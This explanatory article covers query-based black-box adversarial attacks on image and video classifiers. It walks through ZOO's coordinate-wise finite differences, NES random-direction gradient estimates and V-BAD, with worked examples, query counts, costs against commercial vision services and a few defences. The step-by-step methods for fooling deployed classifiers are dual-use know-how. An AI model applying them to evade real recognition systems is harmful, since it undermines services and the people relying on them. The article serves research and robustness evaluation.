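# Query-based black-box attacks on image classifiers and their use against video models

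## What a black-box attacker can see, and why video is harder

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "panda", often with a score for each possible label. In a query-based black-box attack, someone who can't see the classifier's internals changes a picture slightly until the classifier gets it wrong. In each query, the attacker submits an altered picture and uses the output to choose the next alteration. Researchers developed most of the standard attacks of this kind on still images between 2017 and 2020. Attacks on video classifiers, which label short clips by the action in them, followed from 2019 and mostly reuse the image methods. Video is harder to attack because a clip has far more pixel values than a picture, which increases the number of queries needed.

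### Adversarial examples and how large a change may be

An adversarial example is an image altered to fool a classifier. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible but carefully chosen change to a test image could arbitrarily change a network's prediction. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines the term in much the same way, as a natural-looking input, made from a real one by a small, well-crafted perturbation, for which the model gives the wrong output. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made Inception v3, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

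For a precise version, write the image as a list $x$ of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, let $f_k(x)$ be the score the classifier gives to class $k$, and let $y$ be the correct class. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, call $\hat{x}$ an adversarial example for $x$ when

$$\arg\max_k f_k(\hat{x}) \neq y, \qquad \|\hat{x}-x\|_p \leq \epsilon, \qquad \hat{x}\in[0,1]^d .$$

So the top-scoring class is wrong, the change stays within a perturbation bound ε, and the result is still a valid image.

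The subscript $p$ sets the norm used to measure the change. Under the l∞ norm, ε caps the change to each single value, and the attacker may alter any number of values. A common choice is ε = 0.05, which is about 13 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Under the l2 norm, ε caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes. The attacker can then make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to thousands. Values of ε under the two norms are not directly comparable. Switching one greyscale pixel from black to white has length 1 under either norm, but shifting every value of a 299×299 colour image by a barely visible 0.05 has an l2 length of about 26. Carlini and Wagner point out that no such distance matches human perception perfectly, and they use these norms largely because earlier work did.

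Other attacks have no fixed bound and try to make the change as small as possible. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that these need significantly more queries than attacks that only have to stay within ε, and they left nearly all of them out of their comparison for that reason. A query count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of attack it describes.

### What comes back from the model

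A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which an output changes as each pixel value changes. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, which is usually the case for anyone attacking a commercial classifier behind a web interface. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), whose paper *ZOO* introduced one of the earliest query-based attacks on neural networks, use "no-box" for the harder case in which the attacker cannot query the model at all.

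When a model accepts queries, what an attacker can do depends a good deal on how much each output reveals. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, distinguishes between models that return the scores of all classes, those that return only the top k scores, and those that return only the predicted label. Score-based attacks use all the scores or just the top k, while label-only attacks, which many papers call "decision-based" or "hard-label", use only the predicted label.

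Real services differ in how much information they return. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) develops attacks for three restricted settings modelled on such services. It describes Google's Cloud Vision interface as returning scores that do not sum to one, for a varying number of top classes. Google Photos attached labels to users' pictures without scores. Suya and colleagues think a deployed classifier is most likely to return top-k scores, yet they found only one attack designed explicitly for that case, the one by Ilyas and colleagues. Much of the published evidence on score-based attacks therefore assumes that the attacker sees more information than a deployed classifier would probably return.

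An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model returns the class the attacker chose. Targeted attacks are harder, and how much harder depends on the target. Carlini and Wagner tested randomly chosen targets as well as the easiest and hardest wrong class for each image. Most black-box papers choose the target at random, so their results describe an average case.

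### Turning the output into a number to lower

"Make the model err" is a yes-or-no condition, and a yes-or-no condition gives no hint of progress. Score-based attackers replace it with an adversarial loss, a number computed from the output that falls as the model gets closer to a mistake. For untargeted attacks Andriushchenko and colleagues use the margin between the true class and the best of the others:

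$$L(\hat{x}) = f_y(\hat{x}) - \max_{k\neq y} f_k(\hat{x}).$$

Suppose the correct class is "cat", with a score of 0.70, and the runner-up is "dog", with 0.20. The margin is 0.50. If a small change to the picture brings the scores to 0.60 and 0.29, the model still predicts "cat", but the margin has dropped to 0.31, so the attacker knows that the change helped. The attack succeeds once the margin falls below zero, because another class then scores higher than the correct one. For a targeted attack, the margin is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score.

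If the model returns all its scores, the attacker can compute the margin exactly. If it returns only the top class and its probability, the attacker can't see the runner-up and can only try to lower the top class's probability. If it returns only the label, the attacker learns only whether the margin is above or below zero, so almost every small change to the image produces the same output as before.

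Given a loss and its gradient, the standard way to lower it is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack for the l∞ bound. Written for a loss that the attacker wants to lower, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x^{t} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla L(x^{t}))\big).$$

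Each value moves by a small fixed amount α, down if its slope is positive and up if its slope is negative. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then clips any value that differs from the original image by more than ε, and the attacker repeats the step from the new point.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, and they treated PGD as the strongest attack of that kind. The conjecture does not cover models with gradient masking, where the local gradients are uninformative even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

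The sign function in the formula is useful to a black-box attacker because it discards the size of each slope and keeps only its direction. Chen and colleagues observe the same thing about an earlier one-step attack of this type and conclude that a fairly rough estimate of the gradient is usually good enough.

### A four-pixel example

Take a grey image of two by two pixels, with $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row, and suppose that the adversarial loss is

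$$L = 2a - b + 0.5c .$$

The gradient is (2, −1, 0.5, 0). Pixel $a$ matters most, raising $b$ lowers the loss, $c$ matters a little, and $d$ does nothing. If each pixel may move by at most ε, the best the attacker can do is to lower $a$ by ε, raise $b$ by ε and lower $c$ by ε, which changes the loss by −2ε − ε − 0.5ε = −3.5ε. A single PGD step with α = ε makes exactly this move. (Under an l2 bound of the same ε, the best possible change is only about −2.29ε, since the three pixels have to share the allowance.)

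Suppose the image starts at $a$ = 0.3, $b$ = 0.5, $c$ = 0.4 and $d$ = 0.5, and ε is 0.1. The loss starts at 0.3. Lowering $a$ alone brings it to 0.1, and raising $b$ too brings it to 0, a tie between the two classes. The model errs only after $c$ is changed as well, which brings the loss to −0.05. A white-box attacker can work all of this out from the formula, but a black-box attacker can only submit four pixel values and see the resulting value of $L$.

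A real network is not a linear formula, but the simplification is less crude than it looks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that the main cause of the vulnerability is that networks behave in a largely linear way. In a linear model, the largest change in the output under an l∞ bound is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, and that sum grows with the number of pixels. The four pixels in the example give 3.5ε. Hundreds of thousands of pixels, each with a tiny slope, can add up to a large effect even though no single pixel has visibly changed. Having so many pixels also means that an attacker who can't see inside the network needs many queries to find the right change.

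### Borrowing a gradient from another model

An attacker can avoid most of the querying by running a white-box attack on a surrogate model, which they hold themselves and can differentiate, and sending the result to the target. This can work because adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, even one with a different number of layers or a different training set, as *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reported. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an early case in which attackers trained a surrogate on inputs labelled by the target, a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. The target then misclassified 84.24% of their adversarial images.

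Transfer is unreliable, though, and Ilyas and colleagues identify targeted attacks as its particular weakness. It also gives the attacker little to do if the first attempt fails, whereas an attacker who can query the target can measure how far off the attempt was. Many later attacks combine the two, using a surrogate to choose what to try and the target's outputs to correct it. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019) took this approach in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, which introduced V-BAD, the first query-based attack on video models, with ordinary image networks as the surrogates.

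### What one gradient costs

The obvious way to estimate a gradient from queries alone is to test one pixel value at a time. The attacker queries the model with the value raised slightly, then with it lowered slightly, and divides the difference in loss by the distance between the raised and lowered values. This estimate, called a finite difference, takes two queries per value, so eight for the four-pixel image.

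Inception v3 takes images of 299×299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values. Chen and colleagues calculate that estimating one gradient takes 536,406 queries, two per value, and an attack may need hundreds of gradient steps. A video clip of 32 frames at 224×224 pixels in three colours has 4,816,896 values, so one gradient would take 9,633,792 queries. Ilyas and colleagues quote a 2018 price for one commercial image classifier of at least 2.40 US dollars per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, one gradient would cost roughly 1,280 dollars for the image and 23,000 dollars for the clip.

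Jiang and colleagues say that videos often have about 100 times as many dimensions as images, but this is right only as a loose average. The clip above has 32 times as many values as one of its own frames, 18 times as many as an Inception v3 input image, and more than 1,500 times as many as a 32×32 image from CIFAR-10, another common test set for image attacks.

An attacker doesn't need the full gradient, because two queries can test any pattern of pixel changes, not just a change to a single value. Such a pattern is called a search direction, and the attacker can estimate how the loss responds to the whole pattern from the finite difference along it. In the four-pixel example, the direction that lowers $a$, raises $b$ and lowers $c$ by equal amounts has a slope of −3.5. An attacker who tried it first would find the best l∞ change after two queries. Raising all four pixels together has a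 slope of 1.5, so lowering them all gains 1.5ε, less than half of the 3.5ε available. Raising $a$, $b$ and $d$ while lowering $c$ has a slope of just 0.5, so testing that direction gains the attacker little. Most query-based attacks differ in how they pick directions, and a good choice matters more when there are more values to change.

### The video models and their test clips

Six video classifiers turn up again and again as targets. They differ mainly in how they handle time.

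- CNN+LSTM runs an ordinary convolutional image network on each frame and feeds the results, in order, to a long short-term memory network, a type of network that carries information forward through a sequence.
- C3D replaces the flat filters of an image network with three-dimensional ones that cover a patch of the picture over several frames.
- I3D, the Inflated 3D ConvNet, gets its three-dimensional filters by extending those of an existing image network through time.
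- TSN, the Temporal Segment Network, divides the video into segments, samples a short snippet from each and pools the predictions.
- TSM, the Temporal Shift Module, moves part of the network's internal features between neighbouring frames, so that a flat image network can mix information over time.
- SlowFast has two branches, one that takes few frames and handles appearance and one that takes many frames and handles motion.

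Researchers still usually test attacks on older video models. Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, attacked C3D, TSN, TSM and SlowFast, whereas Jiang and colleagues had used CNN+LSTM and I3D.

The clips come from three datasets of human actions. UCF-101 has 13,320 YouTube videos in 101 classes, from playing instruments to sports. HMDB-51 has just under 7,000 clips in 51 classes, including facial actions. Kinetics-400 is much larger, with about 240,000 clips of around ten seconds in 400 classes. Even without an attack, the models misclassify many clips in all three. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, I3D classified 91.3% of UCF-101 correctly but only 63.7% of HMDB-51, and CNN+LSTM reached 44.4% on HMDB-51. Attackers start only from clips that the model classifies correctly, because an untargeted attack on a misclassified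 clip would count as a success without changing the clip.

### Counting successes and queries

Three numbers describe an attack's performance. The query budget is the maximum number of queries the attack can make on one input before the attempt counts as failed. The success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which it finds an adversarial example within that budget. The average query number is the mean number of queries per attack, though papers differ on whether they include failed attacks.

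That difference can reverse a ranking. Jiang and colleagues set a budget of 300,000 queries and average over successful attacks only. In one experiment on 20 classes of UCF-101, they compared versions of V-BAD that differed only in the pattern of pixel changes from which each step starts. A "static" pattern, which pushes every value the same way, needed 51,786 queries on average and succeeded on 70% of the clips. A "random" pattern, which pushes each value up or down by chance, needed 107,499 and succeeded on 95%. The static average is about half the random one, but it leaves out the 30% of clips on which the attack used up its budget and failed, which are presumably the hard ones. Counting each failure as 300,000 queries raises the averages to about 126,250 for static and 117,124 for random, which puts random ahead.

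The reversal is narrow and depends on the budget. If each failure counted as fewer than roughly 263,000 queries, static would still do better on these figures. Counting each failure as the full budget is also only a convention, since nobody knows how many more queries those clips would have needed, or whether any number would have been enough. Still, an average over successes is hard to interpret without the success rate, because a weak attack can get a low average by failing on every difficult clip.

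Comparisons between papers can also mix query budgets. Ramesh Babu and colleagues state a limit of 10,000 queries, but their comparison lists an older attack on C3D that averages 14,160 queries on UCF-101 with a 30% success rate. That average is impossible under a 10,000-query limit, so the older figure must come from a larger budget or a different way of counting queries.

Small samples also add some noise to the results. Jiang and colleagues drew one clip per class for their main tests, or 51 clips for HMDB-51, so a different outcome on one clip changes the success rate by about two percentage points.

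## ZOO: estimating the gradient one pixel at a time

Chen and colleagues adapted one of the strongest white-box attacks, by Carlini and Wagner, to models that the attacker can only query. Their attack, ZOO, is named for zeroth order optimization, which minimises a function using its values but not its derivatives. ZOO rewrites the original attack's loss so that the attacker can compute it from the returned scores, and replaces the true gradient with finite differences, one pixel value at a time. According to *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019), it was the first black-box attack to work by estimating the target's gradient. Estimating one full gradient on Inception v3 takes more than half a million queries, so much of the method is designed to avoid doing so.

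### A loss built from probabilities

Carlini and Wagner's attack is one of those with no fixed bound ε. It minimises

$$\|x-x_0\|_2^2 + c\,L(x,t), \qquad x\in[0,1]^d ,$$

where $x_0$ is the original image, $t$ is the target class and the constant $c$ sets how much weight success gets against staying close to the original. Carlini and Wagner computed $L$ from the logits, the raw numbers a network produces just before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. A black-box attacker doesn't see logits, so Chen and colleagues used the logarithms of the probabilities instead:

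$$L(x,t)=\max\Big\{\max_{k\neq t}\log f_k(x)-\log f_t(x),\; -\kappa\Big\}.$$

For an untargeted attack, the loss is the log-probability of the correct class minus that of the most probable other class. ZOO sets the safety margin κ to 0, so in a targeted attack the loss stops falling as soon as the target class is as probable as the most probable other class. After that, the attack can only improve by moving back towards the original image.

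The logarithm matters because a well-trained network often gives nearly all the probability to one class. For example, Inception v3 gave one of ZOO's test images, a bagel, a 97.0% probability of being a bagel and 0.0006% of being a grand piano. If a small change to the image doubles the piano's probability to 0.0012%, the difference between the two probabilities falls by only 0.000006. The difference between their logarithms falls from about 12.0 to 11.3, which an attacker can easily detect.

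Replacing logits with log-probabilities loses nothing if the network ends in a softmax. Softmax sets $f_k = e^{Z_k}/\sum_j e^{Z_j}$, where $Z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. Subtracting one log-probability from another cancels the sum and gives $\log f_k - \log f_t = Z_k - Z_t$, the logit difference that Carlini and Wagner used. But the model must return every probability to many digits. If a service rounded the piano's 0.0006% to zero, the attacker would have to take the logarithm of zero, which is undefined.

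### Two queries for one slope

To estimate the slope of the loss in pixel value $i$, ZOO uses the symmetric difference quotient:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{L(x+he_i)-L(x-he_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ is a change of 1 in value $i$ and 0 everywhere else, and $h$ is 0.0001. Applied to the four-pixel image, with $L = 2a - b + 0.5c$ and a starting loss of 0.3, this takes eight queries:

| Pixel | Loss with the pixel raised by 0.0001 | Loss with it lowered by 0.0001 | Difference ÷ 0.0002 |
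|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.3002 | 0.2998 | 2 |
| $b$ | 0.2999 | 0.3001 | −1 |
| $c$ | 0.30005 | 0.29995 | 0.5 |
| $d$ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The last column is the gradient (2, −1, 0.5, 0), which is exact because the loss is linear. The attacker can now take the same PGD step as a white-box attacker. The two queries for $d$ contributed nothing to this step, but the attacker could not have known that beforehand.

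On a curved loss, the estimate has an error that shrinks with $h^2$. A one-sided estimate, which compares a single raised value with the unchanged image, needs only about half as many queries, but its error shrinks only with $h$. *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (Hayes, 2018) compared the two estimates in an attack that used random patterns of changes instead of single pixels. The two-sided versions succeeded on all 1,000 images with steps of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. A one-sided version succeeded on 9.88% of the images with a step of 0.01 and on 99.89% with a step of 0.0001, where its median of 10,244 queries was lower than that of any two-sided run.

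ZOO's own step is about a fortieth of one level on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and an ordinary image file stores only whole levels. If the raised and lowered images are saved to such a file, both round back to the same picture and every estimated slope is zero. In *GenAttack*, Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested a related obstacle. Against a defence that removed three bits of colour depth from each input, ZOO succeeded on 8% of ImageNet images, and against JPEG compression it succeeded on none. Their own attack, which evolves a small population of altered images instead of estimating a gradient, reached 95% and 89%, though they allowed it larger changes in the JPEG test. A bigger step might help ZOO against rounding, since a step of 0.01 is two and a half levels and worked well in Hayes's two-sided attacks.

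Noise in the output is also a problem, because dividing by $2h$ multiplies any random error in the difference by 5,000. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) reports that slightly randomising a model's output, without affecting its accuracy, made ZOO fail even after the attacker adapted to the defence.

### Updating 128 values at a time

An attacker who estimates every slope before changing the image needs enough queries for a full gradient at every step. ZOO instead uses coordinate descent, which picks a pixel value at random, estimates its slope and changes that value immediately. To use the graphics processor efficiently, Chen and colleagues handled 128 values in each iteration, which took 256 queries. Covering every value of an Inception v3 image once still takes about 2,100 iterations and as many queries as one full gradient, but ZOO updates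 the image after each iteration, so each new estimate starts from an improved version.

They tried two rules for how far to move each value. One is ADAM, a standard optimiser for training neural networks. For each pixel value it keeps a running average of the estimated slopes and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so that a value whose slope keeps the same sign moves steadily while one whose slope flips back and forth hardly moves. The other is Newton's method, which also needs the curvature:

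$$\hat h_i=\frac{L(x+he_i)-2L(x)+L(x-he_i)}{h^2}.$$

The attacker already has the two outer terms from the slope estimate, and $L(x)$ is the same for all 128 values, so estimating the curvatures requires only one extra query per iteration. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature to estimate the distance to the minimum. If the curvature is zero, as it is everywhere in the linear four-pixel example, or negative, ZOO uses the slope alone to set the step.

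ADAM usually worked better than Newton's method. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the average change had an l2 length of 0.40 with ADAM and 0.54 with Newton's method, at almost identical success rates. Chen and colleagues don't explain the gap. Rounding error may contribute, because the curvature formula divides by $h^2$, which is 0.00000001.

### Three devices for large images

Even with coordinate descent, 268,203 values are too many to work through repeatedly. Chen and colleagues therefore searched over a small noise image of 32×32 pixels in three colours, enlarged it to 299×299 by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values smoothly, and added the result to the full-resolution picture. Changing one value in the small image changes a soft-edged patch of the full picture. One pass over the 3,072 values takes 24 iterations and 6,144 queries, about an eighty-seventh as many as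 before.

Coarse noise may be unable to fool the model, so for difficult images the attack enlarges the search space in stages, which Chen and colleagues call a hierarchical attack. It starts at 32×32. When the loss stops falling noticeably, it rescales the noise found so far to 64×64 and continues, then does the same at 128×128. The number of values rises from 3,072 to 12,288 and then 49,152, but the noise from the previous stage gives each larger search a useful starting point.

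In the larger spaces, the order in which ZOO samples values also matters. Pixels near the main object tend to matter more than those in the corners, so ZOO samples values in proportion to their apparent importance. It divides the noise into small regions, finds the largest change made so far in each, and turns these maxima into sampling probabilities, which it updates as the attack proceeds. In the four-pixel example, ZOO would sample $a$ more often than $d$. At 32×32, Chen and colleagues sampled evenly, so that the attack searched the whole small space before favouring any part of it.

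### Results on small images

Images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 are small enough to attack without these techniques. On each set, Chen and colleagues ran 200 untargeted attacks and 900 targeted ones, in which they tried to get each of 100 images classified as each of its nine wrong classes. They compared ZOO with the white-box attack it adapts, and with that same attack run on a surrogate model trained on the target's outputs. The table gives success rates, with the average l2 length of the change in brackets.

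| Attack | White-box | ZOO with ADAM | Through a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 100% (1.48) | 100% (1.50) | 33.3% (3.61) |
| MNIST, targeted | 100% (2.01) | 98.9% (1.99) | 26.7% (5.27) |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100% (0.18) | 100% (0.20) | 25.3% (2.97) |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 100% (0.38) | 96.8% (0.40) | 5.3% (5.74) |

ZOO comes very close to the white-box attack in both respects. The surrogate does poorly even though it had the same architecture as the target, an advantage a real attacker would rarely have. But its training started from only 150 images, which made it a weaker surrogate.

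Chen and colleagues report the time per attack for these tests (one to four minutes with ADAM) but not the number of queries, and later reruns disagree widely on that number. Alzantot and colleagues found a median of 2,118,222 queries on MNIST and 2,064,798 on CIFAR-10. Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, found means of 13,325 to 35,738 on MNIST and 10,015 to 25,538 on CIFAR-10, depending on the starting value of $c$. Huan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh, two of ZOO's inventors, worked on both reruns, so unfamiliarity with the code is unlikely to explain the difference.

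The two groups probably counted different things. Tu and colleagues counted queries only up to the first adversarial image, and they searched a reduced space even on these small images. ZOO's original settings allow up to nine complete runs per image to find the best $c$. On CIFAR-10, nine runs of 1,000 iterations take 2,304,000 queries, slightly more than the median that Alzantot and colleagues report. Their median appears to count queries for the whole procedure, including the long refinement after the first success.

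### Inception v3

The untargeted test on Inception v3 used the 32×32 noise image without staged enlargement. From a pool of 150 ImageNet pictures, Chen and colleagues attacked those that the network classified correctly, and stopped each attack after 1,500 iterations, or about 20 minutes. ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of them, and the white-box attack on 100%. The average l2 length of ZOO's changes was 1.20, about three times the white-box attack's 0.37. This is still very small for an image of this size, because a change of that length spread evenly would shift each value by only about 0.6 on the 0 to 255 scale.

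The iteration limit caps the attack at 1,500 × 128 × 2 = 384,000 queries per image, fewer than it takes to estimate the full gradient once. That is enough to update each of the 3,072 noise values an average of 62.5 times, but too few to update every value in the full image even once. At the price Ilyas and colleagues quote for a commercial classifier, these queries would cost about 916 dollars.

### From bagel to grand piano

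Chen and colleagues attempted one targeted attack on Inception v3. They chose a hard case, an image of a bagel for which the untargeted attack had found no adversarial example in the 32×32 space. They made "grand piano" the target and used all three devices, enlarging the noise to 64×64 at iteration 2,000 and to 128×128 at iteration 10,000. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. It used the rest of its 20,000 iterations to shrink the change to the image, for a total of 5.12 million queries and about 260 minutes.

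"Grand piano" ranked first with a probability of just over 0.6%, while "bagel" had fallen from 97.0% to about 0.6%. With κ at 0, the loss stops decreasing once a wrong class ranks first, so the attack doesn't widen the margin. The rest of the probability must have been spread over more than 160 other classes, so a service that withheld labels below a modest confidence threshold would probably have returned nothing for this image.

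They then repeated the attack with one component left out each time:

| Version | First success (iteration) | Final l2 length | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything included | 15,227 | 3.43 | 11.7 |
| No staged enlargement | never | – | 62.4 |
| No importance sampling | 17,403 | 3.63 | 13.2 |
| No ADAM reset | 15,227 | 3.48 | 12.1 |

The ADAM reset clears the optimiser's running averages at the first success. Without it, old averages keep pushing the probabilities further apart when the attack should be reducing the change to the image. The reset made the final change less than 2% smaller. Importance sampling made the attack succeed 2,176 iterations sooner, saving about 557,000 queries. The attack succeeded only with staged enlargement.

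These comparisons use only one image and one target, with values drawn at random, so a 12% gap in iterations could easily be due to chance. The failure without staged enlargement is harder to attribute to chance, because that version's loss was still far from zero when the iterations ran out.

In larger tests, targeted attacks with ZOO again took millions of queries, but their success rates differed widely. Tu and colleagues attacked 50 ImageNet pictures with random targets, and ZOO succeeded on 76% after a mean of 2,226,405 queries. Alzantot and colleagues attacked 100 and succeeded on 18%, with a median of 2,611,456 queries among the successes. One likely reason for the difference is the constant $c$, which sets how much weight the attack puts on fooling the model. Chen and colleagues had fixed it at 10 for Inception v3, while Tu and colleagues multiplied it by ten after every 1,000 iterations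 without a success.

### What later attacks kept and dropped

Tu and colleagues also ran the most informative comparison, because they changed how ZOO picks directions but kept its small noise image. Their attack, AutoZOOM, adds a random pattern to all 3,072 noise values and adjusts them all according to the classifier's response, using two queries per step. It succeeded on all 50 ImageNet pictures after a mean of 14,229 queries, less than a hundredth of ZOO's figure. Its first adversarial images had about three times ZOO's distortion per pixel, but that accounts for little of the saving. When they counted queries until the distortion fell below a common ceiling, the means were 15,064 for AutoZOOM and 2,296,294 for ZOO.

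The small noise image was just as necessary. When Tu and colleagues applied random patterns to the full-size picture instead, the attack did not succeed within 200,000 queries. They also replaced the bilinear enlargement with an autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild natural images from a compressed form. This lowered the mean number of queries only to 13,525, so simple resizing provides nearly all the benefit.

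Measuring slopes one at a time gives an attacker more accuracy than the attack needs. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) gave a one-step attack the true sign of the gradient for a random 20% of an image's values and random signs for the rest, and it still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Finding the true signs for that 20%, at two queries per value, would take about 107,000 queries. A random pattern gives a poor estimate of any individual slope but tests every value at once. The NES attack averages over such patterns. Its inventors estimate that it needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than ZOO, though they did not compare the two directly.

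Some methods fall between changing single values and using fully random patterns. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) describes one that divides pixel values into random groups and estimates one slope for each group. Jiang and colleagues used grouped finite differences as a baseline on video models.

Outside adversarial attacks, researchers still estimate gradients one coordinate at a time. *Zeroth-Order Negative Curvature Finding* (2022) notes that, with $d$ values, a coordinate-wise estimate takes $d$ times as many queries as an estimate from one random direction but has lower error. *DeepZero* (2023) trained neural networks without derivatives and got better accuracy from coordinate-wise estimates than from random-direction estimates, even when the latter used $d$ directions. In *Turning Stale Gradients into Stable Gradients* (2026), a coordinate-wise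 method matched random-direction methods on classification tasks and stayed stable on a regression task where the random-direction methods diverged.

It is also unclear how many of the queries are unavoidable. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2026) points out that some extra queries are natural, because each query returns one number while a gradient has $d$. It adds that how the minimum number of queries grows with $d$ remains unknown even for standard convex problems, which are much simpler than a neural network's loss.

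## NES: estimating the gradient from random directions

ZOO uses two queries to estimate the slope with respect to each pixel value, whereas the attack that Ilyas and colleagues published in 2018 uses two queries to test a random pattern that changes every value at once. It repeats the test with a few dozen patterns, combines the results into an estimate of the whole gradient, and takes an ordinary PGD step. The estimate is almost at right angles to the true gradient, but the attack still made Inception v3 return a chosen wrong class for nearly every image.

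The attack is named after the method it borrows, natural evolution strategies (NES), which optimises a function without using its derivatives. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020) point out in *AdvFlow* that the attack literature uses the name loosely, because "natural" refers to a rescaling of the gradient that these attacks leave out. With the noise that Ilyas and colleagues use, the rescaling would only multiply the gradient by a constant, without changing its signs.

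### Differentiating a smoothed loss

NES replaces the adversarial loss $L$ with its average over noisy copies of the image:

$$L_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[L(x+\sigma\delta)\big],$$

where δ is a list of $d$ independent random numbers from the standard normal (Gaussian) distribution and σ sets the strength of the noise. If σ is small, the smoothed loss has nearly the same gradient as $L$. Its advantage is that the attacker can write this gradient using values of the loss alone.

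To see how, let $\pi(\theta\mid x)$ be the probability density of getting the noisy image θ from the image $x$. Then

$$\nabla_x\int L(\theta)\,\pi(\theta\mid x)\,d\theta=\int L(\theta)\,\pi(\theta\mid x)\,\nabla_x\log\pi(\theta\mid x)\,d\theta .$$

For a fixed θ, the unknown $L(\theta)$ doesn't depend on $x$, so only the density needs differentiating, and the attacker chose the density. The right-hand side uses the fact that the derivative of a logarithm is the derivative divided by the value, so $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. For Gaussian noise, $\nabla_x\log\pi$ is $(\theta-x)/\sigma^2$, or $\delta/\sigma$, which gives

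$$\nabla L_\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(x+\sigma\delta)\,\delta\big].$$

The attacker could therefore query some noisy copies, multiply each noise pattern by the loss it produced, and average the results, but this converges very slowly. On the four-pixel image the loss is 0.3, so with σ at 0.001 the formula multiplies every pattern by about 300, and the slope along the pattern typically changes that multiplier by only two or three. The 300 carries no information about the gradient, but averaging it out takes a huge number of patterns.

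Ilyas and colleagues remove it by using every pattern together with its opposite. With $n$ random directions $u_1,\dots,u_n$ and $2n$ queries, the estimate becomes

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{L(x+\sigma u_i)-L(x-\sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\,u_i .$$

The fraction is the same symmetric difference quotient that ZOO uses, taken along a random direction instead of a single pixel value. For small σ, it equals the slope of the loss along $u_i$. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the same work, rewrites the formula this way to show that NES is a finite-difference method. The average weights each direction by its slope, so directions along which the loss barely changes have little influence.

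The attack then uses the estimate in place of the gradient in PGD:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(x^t-\eta\,\mathrm{sgn}(\hat g_t)\big).$$

For a targeted attack, the loss can be minus the probability of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues set the step η to 0.01 and ε to 0.05, so a pixel value that moves the same way for five steps in a row reaches the bound.

One-sided estimates also cancel the constant, and they let the attacker try almost twice as many directions as opposite pairs do with the same number of queries. *Structured Evolution with Compact Architectures for Scalable Policy Optimization* (2018) gives one example in which the one-sided estimate is better and another in which pairs are better. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) found that a one-sided method did slightly better than NES in untargeted attacks on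 1,000 ImageNet images. On Inception v3, the one-sided method succeeded on 97.7% of images with an average of 1,309 queries, while NES succeeded on 95.5% with an average of 1,718. The two attacks also drew their random directions differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pairing.

### Two directions on the four-pixel image

The four-pixel loss $L = 2a - b + 0.5c$ has the gradient (2, −1, 0.5, 0). Suppose the attacker tries the two directions below with σ = 0.001. Their entries are 1 and −1 instead of Gaussian numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

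| Direction | Loss after adding it | Loss after subtracting it | Slope | Slope × direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, 1) | 0.3005 | 0.2995 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | 0.3035 | 0.2965 | 3.5 | (3.5, −3.5, 3.5, 3.5) |
| Average | | | | (2, −1.5, 1.5, 2) |

The first direction alone gives the right sign for $a$ but the wrong signs for $b$ and $c$. The average has all three signs right because the second direction has seven times the slope and outweighs the first. A sign step of 0.1 then lowers $a$, raises $b$ and lowers $c$, which reduces the loss from 0.3 to −0.05, as a step with the exact gradient would. The estimate took four queries instead of ZOO's eight.

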